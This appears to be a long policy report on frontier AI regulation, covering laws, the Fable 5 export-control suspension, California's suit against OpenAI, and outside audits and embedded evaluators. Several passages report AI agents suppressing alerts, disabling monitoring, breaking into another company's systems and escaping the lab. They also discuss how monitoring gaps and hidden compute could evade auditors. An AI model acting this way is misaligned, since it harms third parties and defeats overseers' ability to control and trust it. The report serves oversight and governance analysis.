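The European Union's AI Act goes further than the state laws by requiring developers of the largest models to reduce risks as well as describe them. These duties normally apply to a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations. Larkspur must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold. It must then test the model, including by attacking it, reduce any serious risks, protect the weights and report serious incidents without undue delay. It must also document how the model works and publish a summary of the training data.

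The duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and require a developer to restrict or withdraw it. Developers have until August 2027 to make older models comply. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Larkspur that would be $60 million, whereas the fine for a violation of SB 53 would be $1 million, or 0.05% of its revenue.

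The Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model reaches the market, so it is unclear how far the Commission could act if an unreleased Larkspur model broke into another company's systems.

The first principle in Amodei's November proposal addresses this gap. Developers would have to assess risks when they start training a new frontier model, when they start using it internally and when they release it, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). They would also have to disclose serious incidents publicly. Mowshowitz supports the idea but doubts that a law could specify a report that Meta or xAI would find hard to game. Larkspur's own staff would choose the tests, interpret them and write the conclusions, so a dishonest company could complete the report without seriously examining the risks, although an honest one would learn a lot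 from it.

Even an honest assessment describes a model only at one moment. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) point out that powerful systems increasingly combine several models with other software, and their abilities depend on that software and on the computing power used to run them. Larkspur could make its model much more dangerous in March by giving it new tools without retraining it, and rules based on training compute would not cover the change. Ball and Ramakrishnan therefore propose regulating large companies rather than individual models, as US law often does in banking and insurance, where products also change quickly.

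Regulating the company makes it easier to require continuous safety management, the approach that Leveson recommends for complex systems. American airlines already have to work this way, and the aviation regulator checks that they do. An inspector at Larkspur would ask how staff had handled last month's alarms, and would not settle for a test the model passed in January. But a company with excellent procedures can still have a dangerous model, so continuous management works better alongside tests than in place of them.

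### Required audits and the fear of capture

A legislature that does not trust a developer's own assessment can require an audit. California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let the attorney general approve private bodies to certify developers, and would have given certified developers a defence against some lawsuits over injury or property damage. AB 1405, another California bill from 2025, proposed a public register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. The bills complement each other, because the legal defence would give developers a strong reason to look for the most lenient certifier, and the register would make such a certifier easier to notice.

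That temptation is a small example of regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control over its regulators. Critics of AI regulation often fear that leading developers will support complicated rules to shut out smaller rivals. The size limits in SB 53 and in Anthropic's framework are evidence against this, because the costs fall on the leaders. A company could still benefit from a rule that its closest rivals find harder to meet, and Anthropic, which already employs many safety staff, might gain in this way from the audits it recommends.

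There is better evidence that companies use their influence to weaken rules. New York's legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated them down to $1 million and $3 million before the law took effect. Colorado rewrote its 2024 AI law after xAI and the federal government sued over it. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, said the new version removed "many important safety and testing requirements".

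Companies also spend heavily on elections. A political group backed by Meta and Google spent $2.4 million on California's legislative races in four days, according to a campaign group's count reported in Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*. Legislators who want to prevent regulatory capture therefore have at least as much reason to worry about exemptions and low fines as about excessive paperwork.

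### Testing with the power to block

Amodei's second principle builds on his June call for outside testing backed by a power to block a model's release. Mynavi News reports that a public agency or approved outsiders would run the tests, and that the power to block could also cover training or internal use. Amodei wants clear procedures for this. Mowshowitz replies that the major developers already test their models, so the important question is whether a bad result has consequences. He wants Anthropic to explain how the law would ensure that it does.

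The power to block internal use is the most important part, because AI agents can leave the laboratory by themselves before release, as OpenAI's did. Observer's *Dario Amodei Wants to Pace A.I* (2026), an opinion piece, would leave developers free to experiment and put the checks before release, as drug regulators do, but experimental drugs don't carry this risk.

Licensing is stricter because it changes what happens when the government does nothing. If Larkspur submits a model to an agency that can block it, and the agency finds no problem by the deadline, Larkspur can go ahead. Under licensing, Larkspur must wait for an official to approve the model, so an agency that has lost half its staff can halt the company just by falling behind.

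American agencies have had such staffing problems. In *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026), WilmerHale expects Congress to investigate how changes in leadership and staffing have affected the federal testing centre, which the government has renamed twice since it began as the US AI Safety Institute. It also says cuts have weakened the federal cybersecurity agency. Approved outsiders could run the tests and supply some of the missing expertise, but officials would still need enough expertise to recognise a poor test. Agencies could also start with the tests they are best equipped to run. The National Security Agency, which runs much of the government's electronic spying, is well placed to judge whether a model can break into networks, but less clearly able to judge whether it deceives its developer.

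Another objection is that the United States would lose ground to China. How much it would lose depends on what a regulator delays. If tests hold up each release by 30 days while Larkspur keeps training its next model, its public models will stay about 30 days behind where they would have been, however many it releases, unless it needs each release to fund or improve the next model. Delays to training can add up, because delaying one model pushes back the start of the next, which may then be delayed again.

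Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" because leading US developers are rarely more than a few months apart. That is a good reason for Anthropic to want a law that also binds OpenAI, but it doesn't show how far ahead of China they are. Congress can also protect that lead in other ways. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Crowell & Moring thinks it may restrict exports of AI chips before the new members arrive in January. According to Observer, China suspects that American calls to slow down are a coordinated attempt to stop it catching up. The objection that rules could let China catch up is weak against disclosure, which takes no time away from training, but serious against a licence that could take months.

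### The executive order of June 2026

The Trump administration chose to have AI models tested without taking the power to block their release. Under the executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", based on classified tests of their hacking ability. Developers may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and may work with officials to choose those partners. They face no penalty if they decline.

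An earlier draft allowed 90 days, and Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that one unsigned version would have made the review mandatory. The final order states that its section on frontier models does not authorise compulsory licensing.

Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* (2026) points out that the order gives no criteria for choosing trusted partners. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told reporters that officials could use the choice against companies in conflict with the administration. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reports that officials had finished the detailed framework by 3 August, but the official who confirmed this did not say what was in it.

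Officials had already been influencing releases informally. In the spring the White House asked Anthropic not to give more customers access to Mythos Preview. Transformer observed that the White House had no specific authority to block the model and no stated threshold for doing so. It quoted Dean Ball, a former adviser to the administration, who called the result "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime". Anthropic could have refused that request, but it had no such choice in June.

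### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

On the evening of 12 June, ten days after the executive order, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. The company could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone.

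The two sides disagreed about the danger. David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead official on AI, said that a trusted partner had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards that could make the model work as a cyberweapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the fault or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the demonstration Anthropic reviewed found only a few minor, known weaknesses, which other public models could find without any bypass of their safeguards. It adds that the government's letter gave no details of its concern.

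When the order arrived, outside lawyers had to guess at its legal basis. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considered export control law the most likely basis and called the authority plausible. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) later identified two grounds. One was a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was a regulation that lets the Commerce Department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Officials can impose either requirement by writing to a single company, without first publishing a rule for comment.

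Both grounds stretched existing law. Export law covers technology, but the department had never treated an AI model itself, apart from its weights or code, as a controlled technology. Anthropic's customers do not receive the weights, and in three opinions between 2009 and 2014 the department had advised that using software remotely was not an export. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to bring remote access under export control, which suggests the department did not already have that power. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking capabilities gave officials a factual reason to worry about foreign spies, but it found no precedent for using that concern to justify a licence requirement for every foreigner in the world.

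A customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers. On 26 June the department exempted some trusted partners from the restriction on Mythos 5 but kept the restriction on Fable 5. It lifted both on 30 June. Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) called the dispute an 18-day standoff.

Critics described the episode as licensing without published standards. Anthropic did literally need a licence before any foreigner could use the models. The executive order's disclaimer did not prevent this, because it limits only the powers that the order creates, and the department used older ones. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) noted at the time that the government had published neither the directive nor its reasons, and urged it to explain what a company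 had to do to remove the threat.

The government has a partial defence. Individual letters are an established tool of export control, an urgent danger may not wait for a public rule, and, judging by Sacks's account, Anthropic knew roughly what officials wanted. But other companies can't learn where the limit is from a complaint sent to one. Rozenshtein wrote that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict models with similar hacking abilities, and the Pentagon was already fighting Anthropic in court over a separate blacklisting. Two weeks later, another developer agreed to a government request to limit the launch of its new models to partners known to the government. A company that changes its launch to satisfy an unpublished standard behaves much as it would under a licence, so the critics' description is largely right for those weeks.

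The suspension showed that a government can take a frontier model off the market within hours, but it is not good evidence that export law can manage the risk. If Anthropic had been able to separate American users from foreign ones, an American criminal could have kept using Fable 5 while the company's foreign safety researchers lost access. Rozenshtein concludes that Congress should set standards and a process if the government is going to switch models on and off. In June, Amodei had asked for protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions" in any power to block models, days before Anthropic received the order.

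### Liability and California's suit against OpenAI

Liability requires no permission and no agency that understands AI. A developer that expects to pay for the harm it causes has a reason to prevent it, and can choose the cheapest way. The incentive weakens when the harm is larger than the company. Suppose that Larkspur's model has a 1% chance of causing $500 billion in damage, and that Larkspur's assets are worth $10 billion. The expected loss to society is

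0.01 × $500 billion = $5 billion

but Larkspur can lose no more than it owns, so its own expected loss is

0.01 × $10 billion = $100 million

Fear of lawsuits would justify a developer spending up to $100 million to prevent the disaster, although preventing it would be worth up to $5 billion to everyone else. The incentive falls further if victims cannot prove which model harmed them. Liability is therefore better suited to frequent, limited harms than to catastrophes.

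California is testing what a court can do when a dangerous event has caused only modest damage. On 16 November 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. His office said the break-in was "entirely foreseeable" because the company had tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), the state is suing under laws much older and broader than SB 53. It alleges that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law by misleading people about its safety practices and letting agents enter other organisations' systems. It also alleges that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, meaning conduct that harms or endangers a whole community.

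The state wants the court to order changes in how OpenAI works and to take any profits from the alleged misconduct. It also wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. The total would depend on how the court counts violations. If it treated each of the 80 or so incidents in the complaint as one violation, each defendant would owe about $200,000. But in 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh implants, after the trial judge had counted misleading communications one by one. For OpenAI, an order to change its testing could matter more than any penalty.

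According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major developer has found. It also pointed to the technical reports it had published and the safeguards it had added. Similar incidents at Anthropic, Meta and Google partly support this reply, but OpenAI could still have been careless, and the state will have to show what a reasonable developer would have done. No court has yet ruled on either claim.

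The suit has already exposed a weakness in enforcement after the fact, which can depend on what the developer investigates and publishes. Bonta relies on OpenAI's own count of incidents and on its published admission that agents inside the company had suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring. He would have had less evidence against a developer that had looked less carefully or published less. Mandatory reporting would therefore make liability fairer and more effective, because a careless company could not protect itself by staying ignorant.

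Proposals differ on how liability and regulation should fit together. SB 813, as introduced, would have given certified developers some protection in court. Amodei, by contrast, thinks following the rules should not excuse a company that failed to take reasonable care. The CLAIM Act, a federal draft from Democratic representative Lori Trahan, would make developers liable when an AI system causes harm by doing something that would be illegal for a person to do. That rule would suit the agent break-ins well, because the victims would not have to apply laws about human intent to software.

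### Federal law after the November elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026. By 1 December they had at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. In one exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice. The question combined worries about electricity bills and dangerous models, so the result does not show how many voters want frontier AI regulation.

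The new majorities take over in January 2027, but most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so at least four Republicans would have to join a united Democratic party. President Trump, whose administration has opposed binding safety rules, can veto a bill until January 2029. Overriding a veto would take two-thirds of each house, including 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives. In *AI After The Midterms, Or What Divided Government Changes For Companies* (2026), Jones Walker expects that Congress will find it easier to investigate and control spending than to change policy.

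Even so, several proposals have support. Senator Maria Cantwell, who is likely to lead the committee responsible for technology, wants enforceable federal standards, independent audits before release and compulsory incident reports. The FRONTIER Act, from Trahan and the Republican representative Jay Obernolte, covers risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. Congress could also pass a bill like this as part of the annual defence bill, which Trump would find harder to veto.

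The main dispute is over preemption, the power of federal law to override state law. Supporters say that differing state rules slow innovation and hurt American companies in competition with other countries. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would override conflicting state laws such as Colorado's. The Electronic Privacy Information Center argues that neither the president nor the commission can cancel a state law without Congress. Congress has been reluctant to override state laws, and in 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ban on state AI rules.

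Alan Butler, who runs the centre, wrote in *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist* (2025) that there was no evidence that AI companies could not comply with existing laws. Larkspur's case mostly supports him on frontier safety. Larkspur could write one framework for California and New York, and could meet both reporting deadlines by always using the shorter one. The patchwork of state laws would become a heavier burden if states began to require different tests, or if one state blocked a model that another had approved.

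The FRONTIER Act originally barred states from imposing new duties on developers in the three areas it covers. If it set a 15-day deadline for incident reports, for instance, a state could not require faster ones. In November Trahan proposed making the federal rules a floor instead, so that stricter state laws would stand and federal law would override weaker ones. Amodei also wants a floor. People would still argue over a floor, because somebody would have to decide which law is stricter. For example, a state law that required a short notice within a day might or might not protect people better than a federal rule that required a full report within two weeks.

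According to National Law Review, a federal override of state laws has become much less likely, and many of the new proposals may not pass before the 2028 elections. A compromise is still possible because the administration wants a single national standard, Democrats want binding duties, and neither can get what it wants without the other. Until they agree, frontier developers in the United States will mostly answer to a few states, the courts, and an executive branch using whatever powers it finds in older laws.

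## Oversight by people outside the company

Most of the duties that lawmakers have placed on developers, or want to, depend on someone being able to check whether a developer has met them. The developer's own staff know the most but have a stake in the answer, so independent oversight gives the job to outsiders. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each agreed to let outside specialists work inside their companies, on quite different terms.

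### Why a company's own report is not enough

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that even staff who resist the pressure to launch can miss a danger, because people in a close team tend to keep their doubts to themselves. They cite the Boeing 737 MAX disasters as a warning about letting a manufacturer certify too much of its own work.

Publishing more information helps only up to a point. Some details of a model's safeguards would help attackers bypass them, others are trade secrets, and many mean little to non-specialists. Letting an outsider read the confidential material and publish a conclusion solves part of this problem. Brundage and colleagues call this frontier AI auditing, meaning outside verification of a developer's safety and security claims using non-public information.

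Several of the paper's authors work for METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, organisations that assess frontier models and would benefit from more demand for audits. But there is evidence that outsiders find things insiders miss. Government testers in Britain and the United States have found faults that developers fixed before release. In the summer of 2026 two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

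### An audit from scope to follow-up

Suppose Larkspur, the fictional San Francisco developer, claims to monitor everything its AI agents do inside the company and hires an auditor to check the claim.

The auditor first has to define the scope, including whether "agents" covers a researcher's half-finished experiment, and whether "monitor" means that software records each action or that someone can stop one. Brundage and colleagues want audits to look at the whole company, because an auditor can assess one system correctly and still misjudge the overall risk. For example, Larkspur might watch its public coding agent closely and ignore an internal version with wider permissions. The contract should therefore let the auditor widen the inquiry after finding something unexpected.

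An auditor with black-box access can only send the model requests and read its answers. White-box access adds the weights and the model's internal computations, and grey-box access falls between the two. The auditor of a monitoring system also needs incident records, logs and interviews with staff. Larkspur can protect its secrets by requiring the auditor to work on its premises and use its laptops, but it should not be able to watch the tests, because it could then prepare its systems for the next audit.

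Before testing, the auditor writes down what would count as a failure, so that nobody can change the criteria after seeing the results. The tests might include repeating some of Larkspur's experiments, trying hard to defeat the monitor, and checking that the version being tested is the one staff use.

Somebody then has to judge whether the evidence is good enough, and there are no generally accepted criteria for this. When METR reviewed part of an Anthropic risk report in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), it asked, among other things, whether the company had supplied enough information to support its major claims. Larkspur should be able to correct factual errors in the draft, but have no say over the conclusion. If it withholds records without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues think the auditor should count that against it, as financial auditors do.

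The board gets the full report, and the public gets a shorter version that should give the scope, the reasoning, the auditor's level of confidence and anything the auditor could not examine.

An outside audit's conclusion, like a company's own risk assessment, may be out of date within weeks. A good report lists the conditions its conclusion depends on, and the conclusion lapses when one of them changes. Auditors might review things that change slowly, such as safety culture, once or twice a year, examine each major training run or incident as it happens, and use software to monitor settings that change daily. They also need to check that weaknesses have been fixed. OpenAI told METR and Redwood that it had fixed every weakness affecting its working safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified this when they published.

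### Four levels of assurance

Two audits of the same company can justify very different amounts of confidence. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers can tell how far to trust an audit's findings.

| Level | Time and rough cost | What the auditor examines | What the auditor still takes on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | One system, mostly from outside, with some internal documents and interviews | Most of what the company says |
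| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | One or more systems in depth, samples of logs, computing records, staff in several departments | That the samples are typical and the company is not deceiving the auditor |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Every model, process and decision, with continuous monitoring | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
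| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | The same, plus the chips themselves and surprise inspections by independent teams | That nobody has an unknown way to cheat |

They recommend AAL-1 as the baseline for frontier AI because auditors can already work at that level. They count METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first examples of such an audit. For its pilot review, METR used test results, internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. Nearly all of this came from Anthropic, so a reader has to trust that the company was candid.

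For the companies closest to the state of the art, the near-term goal is AAL-2. Their models are the least understood and potentially the most dangerous, and an AAL-1 audit can miss the difference between what a policy requires and what staff do. Brundage and colleagues stress that the cost estimates are very uncertain, but $1 million is less than 1% of the hundreds of millions it takes to develop a leading system. Protecting trade secrets and finding enough qualified auditors are harder problems. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-2 could be ready by the middle of the year if companies invested in solving the trade secrets problem.

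AAL-3 is much harder because the auditor has to rule out most concealment. To rule out a secret training run, an auditor must account for nearly all of the developer's computing power, which is technically difficult. The auditor also needs safe access to the weights, software that detects changes in a model's behaviour, and a source of pay other than the company. AAL-4 is meant to work even against a rich and determined cheat, as the checks in an arms control treaty are. It would require tamper-evident records across the developer's infrastructure, chips that can produce proof of what they have run, and laboratories that take sample chips apart to look for tampering. Anthropic and the UK's testing institute have tested one of the secure computing methods involved, but only on small systems outside production. Brundage and colleagues guessed that AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4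 late that year, if serious investment began soon.

### Can an auditor confirm that Larkspur monitors everything?

At AAL-1, the auditor would read Larkspur's monitoring policy, interview the head of the monitoring team and get a signed statement that the system covers every agent. The auditor could perhaps also give the audited agent an obviously forbidden task and see whether an alarm went off. These checks could confirm that a monitor exists, that it catches a blatant violation, and that the documents contain no glaring gap. They could not confirm that the monitoring covers everything, because the auditor would have only Larkspur's statement as evidence.

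At AAL-2, the auditor could compare the claim with the records. The obvious approach is to pick sessions from the monitor's logs and check them, but a session that the monitor missed would not be in its logs. The auditor needs a list from another source, such as Larkspur's records of who used its computing power. From that list the auditor picks sessions at random and looks for each one in the logs. The chance of finding at least one gap is

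1 − (1 − f)^n

where f is the share of sessions that went unmonitored and n is the number the auditor checks. If 1% of sessions went unmonitored, checking 300 would reveal a gap about 95% of the time. If only one session in 10,000 did, the same check would reveal it about 3% of the time, and that one session could be the agent that breaks out.

The auditor would also ask engineers whether they ever start agents in a way that avoids the monitor, and find out what happened after past alarms. At AAL-2, the auditor might conclude that during those months the monitor covered nearly all agent sessions in the systems examined, and that staff responded to the alarms in the sample. Larkspur could still be hiding a cluster of chips that appears in no record the auditor saw, and ruling that out would require an AAL-3 or AAL-4 audit.

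### Embedded evaluators and bank examiners

An embedded evaluator works inside the developer with nearly the same access as an employee, and stays on rather than leaving once a report is finished, as an ordinary auditor does. In his September essay on pacing, quoted in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), Amodei committed Anthropic to giving such a team ongoing, "employee-like access". The team would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of finished models and of the process that trains them. Sam Altman promised the same access at OpenAI that day, 12 September.

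Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, the company reasons that a large bank understands its own risks better than any outsider, so examiners work on site to spot dangerous risk-taking in time. Anthropic admits the comparison is imperfect.

The arrangement's greatest weakness is the evaluators' lack of power. A bank can't send its examiners home if it dislikes their findings, because they answer to the state. Gyges objects that Anthropic can take back any authority METR has over it. The team is also small. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", and points out that large banks get whole teams of resident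 examiners and decades of established procedure. Both criticisms are right about the present arrangement. A law could give evaluators authority that the company can't revoke, and Amodei's November proposals would make embedded evaluators part of federal legislation. A larger team would fix the staffing problem, if enough suitable people exist.

### What Anthropic agreed

Anthropic announced its terms in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026). Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with a colleague. METR's other researchers can't see the six employees' work, even if they work with Anthropic on something else.

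Outside evaluators cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the models' architecture, although Anthropic says it will generally try to share architectural details when the stakes justify it. It worries about leaks because evaluators may also work for its rivals. The limit on architectural details matters more for judging whether a new design makes a model harder to oversee than for checking whether the company follows its own rules.

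CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers of evaluator. Those in the lowest tier conduct narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may challenge in public. METR is in the top tier, with similar publication rights and employee-like access. The lowest tier includes SecureBio, a nonprofit that reviews the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. Most of Anthropic's evaluators could therefore be working under much tighter terms than METR.

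### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. The details below come mainly from statements Zvi Mowshowitz collected in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Assessor | What it examines | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months; selected models, training data, monitoring records and approved staff | Two reports, after OpenAI has requested any redactions |
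| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Versions of the model saved during the run, samples of its behaviour, and monitoring records for that run | Findings, after OpenAI has redacted confidential information |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; selected models, tests, safety documents and approved researchers | Nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
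| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training, so that staff can correct faults | "Deep access", without a published definition | General lessons; the main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo will test four claims: that training did not reward models for undermining their developers, that hard tests do not provoke such behaviour, that models have not tried it during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal it if they did. The third is about events inside the company, which outsiders have rarely been able to check. Transluce and OpenAI also plan a longer assessment in early 2027, and METR may do a broader study of OpenAI's monitoring if the two can agree on its scope.

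But the access falls well short of an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, complained in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the assessors seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read Slack, the internal messaging system. If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before they can discuss anything of substance. Apollo also can't publish what it learns in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI in many cases approves each member of the research team. (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI.)

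OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors. It says assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Lama Ahmad, who leads its assurance work, says assessors have deep access to the tools and models most relevant to the safety claims in question.

That defence works for questions about a particular model, but not for questions about how the company behaves. Someone looking for deceptive behaviour in a training run needs the run's records more than informal conversations with staff. To find a failure like OpenAI's mishandling of the May warning, an evaluator would look to staff messages and unplanned conversations, which OpenAI has restricted. Mowshowitz also notes that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments, the first task in Amodei's description of the evaluators'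 job. The November programme is a set of specialised audits, and OpenAI has not yet delivered what Altman promised.

### The October dismissals

In October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers who had been closely involved in METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the company's technical contact for the outside investigators.

According to thezvi, the stated reason was inappropriate sharing of information during an outside collaboration on safety. The researchers have drawn attention to the promise of embedded evaluation, which they believe OpenAI is abandoning. Mikita Balesni says that in the week he left, outside auditors were negotiating for slightly better access. He says he asked colleagues why this was necessary when Altman had already made a public commitment, and nobody had a good answer. Korbak called Altman's promise "an awkward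 overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back".

Both accounts could be true, because a person can break a confidentiality rule and still be right about a broken promise. Without knowing what the researchers shared and with whom, outsiders can't judge whether the dismissals were fair. Even if they were, an employee thinking of telling an assessor about a problem now knows that three colleagues lost their jobs over dealings with outsiders, and may keep quiet. METR proposed in October that developers allow private interviews with staff, and Brundage and colleagues want protected channels for whistleblowers. Either would help OpenAI show that its rules protect trade secrets and do not hide bad news.

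### Money, people and the right to publish

The simplest threat to an auditor's independence is that its client can take its business elsewhere. More than 100 AI researchers signed a letter on 18 September asking that frontier developers own no part of evaluators, do no other significant business with them, and not tie their pay to what they find. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reported the letter alongside a deal that illustrates the problem, in which Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture for embedded evaluation. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic says the money should eventually come from a shared pool or from governments.

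Accenture is large enough to survive losing one client, which gives it some protection. But ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* notes that Accenture also helps businesses and governments deploy AI, so it has its own reasons to want customers to trust the technology. Goodfire is even closer to the company it evaluates. The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's new role looks a lot like contract work.

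METR takes no money from AI companies or their executives. It is much better funded than it was, with roughly $71 million in funding commitments compared with $13.6 million in 2024, although commitments may cover several years. It is still small beside the companies it examines. Anthropic's share of the Accenture deal alone would average at least $200 million a year.

David Sacks, the former White House adviser, has questioned METR's independence on other grounds, pointing to its ties with Anthropic's investors and staff. METR has acknowledged that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those people. Gyges argues that an accountant with similar ties would have to withdraw. That standard may be too strict for a field this small, because excluding everyone with friends at a developer would rule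 out many of the people who know how to do the work. As a compromise, Brundage and colleagues suggest letting a developer's recent employees help with narrow technical tasks but not lead an audit, and barring lead auditors from holding shares in the company.

The shortage of people affected the outside investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. Three researchers had six days on site and so much material that they "had to heavily delegate our analysis to AI agents", whose judgement they considered much worse than a person's. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, said the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

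Independence also means little if the company decides what the public learns. CNA reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what reviewers could publish. Companies have secrets worth protecting, so a good test of independence is whether an evaluator may tell readers that something is missing. In the summer pilot at OpenAI, METR and Redwood gave the company a 61-page report but published only a broad summary, and they could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. Terms have improved within a few months. Anthropic now lets METR object to redactions in public. Apollo can explain how OpenAI's redactions weaken its conclusions, and can say so if the company refuses to confirm something.

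Heavy redaction is a problem even when everyone knows about it. In November METR reported that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the company "redacted a lot" and that this makes METR's work harder to check. He says the missing details would have shown competitors how to speed up. This is a good reason, but it means readers have to trust METR instead of Anthropic, which is an improvement only if METR deserves that trust.

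### Government institutes and the White House Accord

Governments can examine models without needing a developer's money. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test models before release. OpenAI describes its agreements with them as voluntary in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI*. Government testers can also use classified knowledge about weapons and cyberattacks that a nonprofit would not have.

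Outside testers often get very little time. miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* reports that the British institute received Claude Sonnet 4.5 seven days before its launch in 2025. SecureBio, a private tester, had eight days with GPT-5.5 in April 2026. A week is enough to run prepared tests, but it leaves testers little time to investigate a strange result and the developer little time to fix a serious problem.

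Governments also struggle to hire specialists and keep up with the technology, and CAISI's troubles in 2026 show how quickly politics can weaken a testing agency. Brundage and colleagues therefore prefer private auditors under public supervision. Governments would set minimum standards and punish negligent auditors, much as they do in finance.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September, provides little of that supervision. The companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators, but the accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. When OpenAI announced its four assessors, it cited the accord but did not mention Altman's promise of employee-like access. A company can meet the accord's loose terms with a much narrower programme than the one Altman described.

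### Lessons from financial auditing

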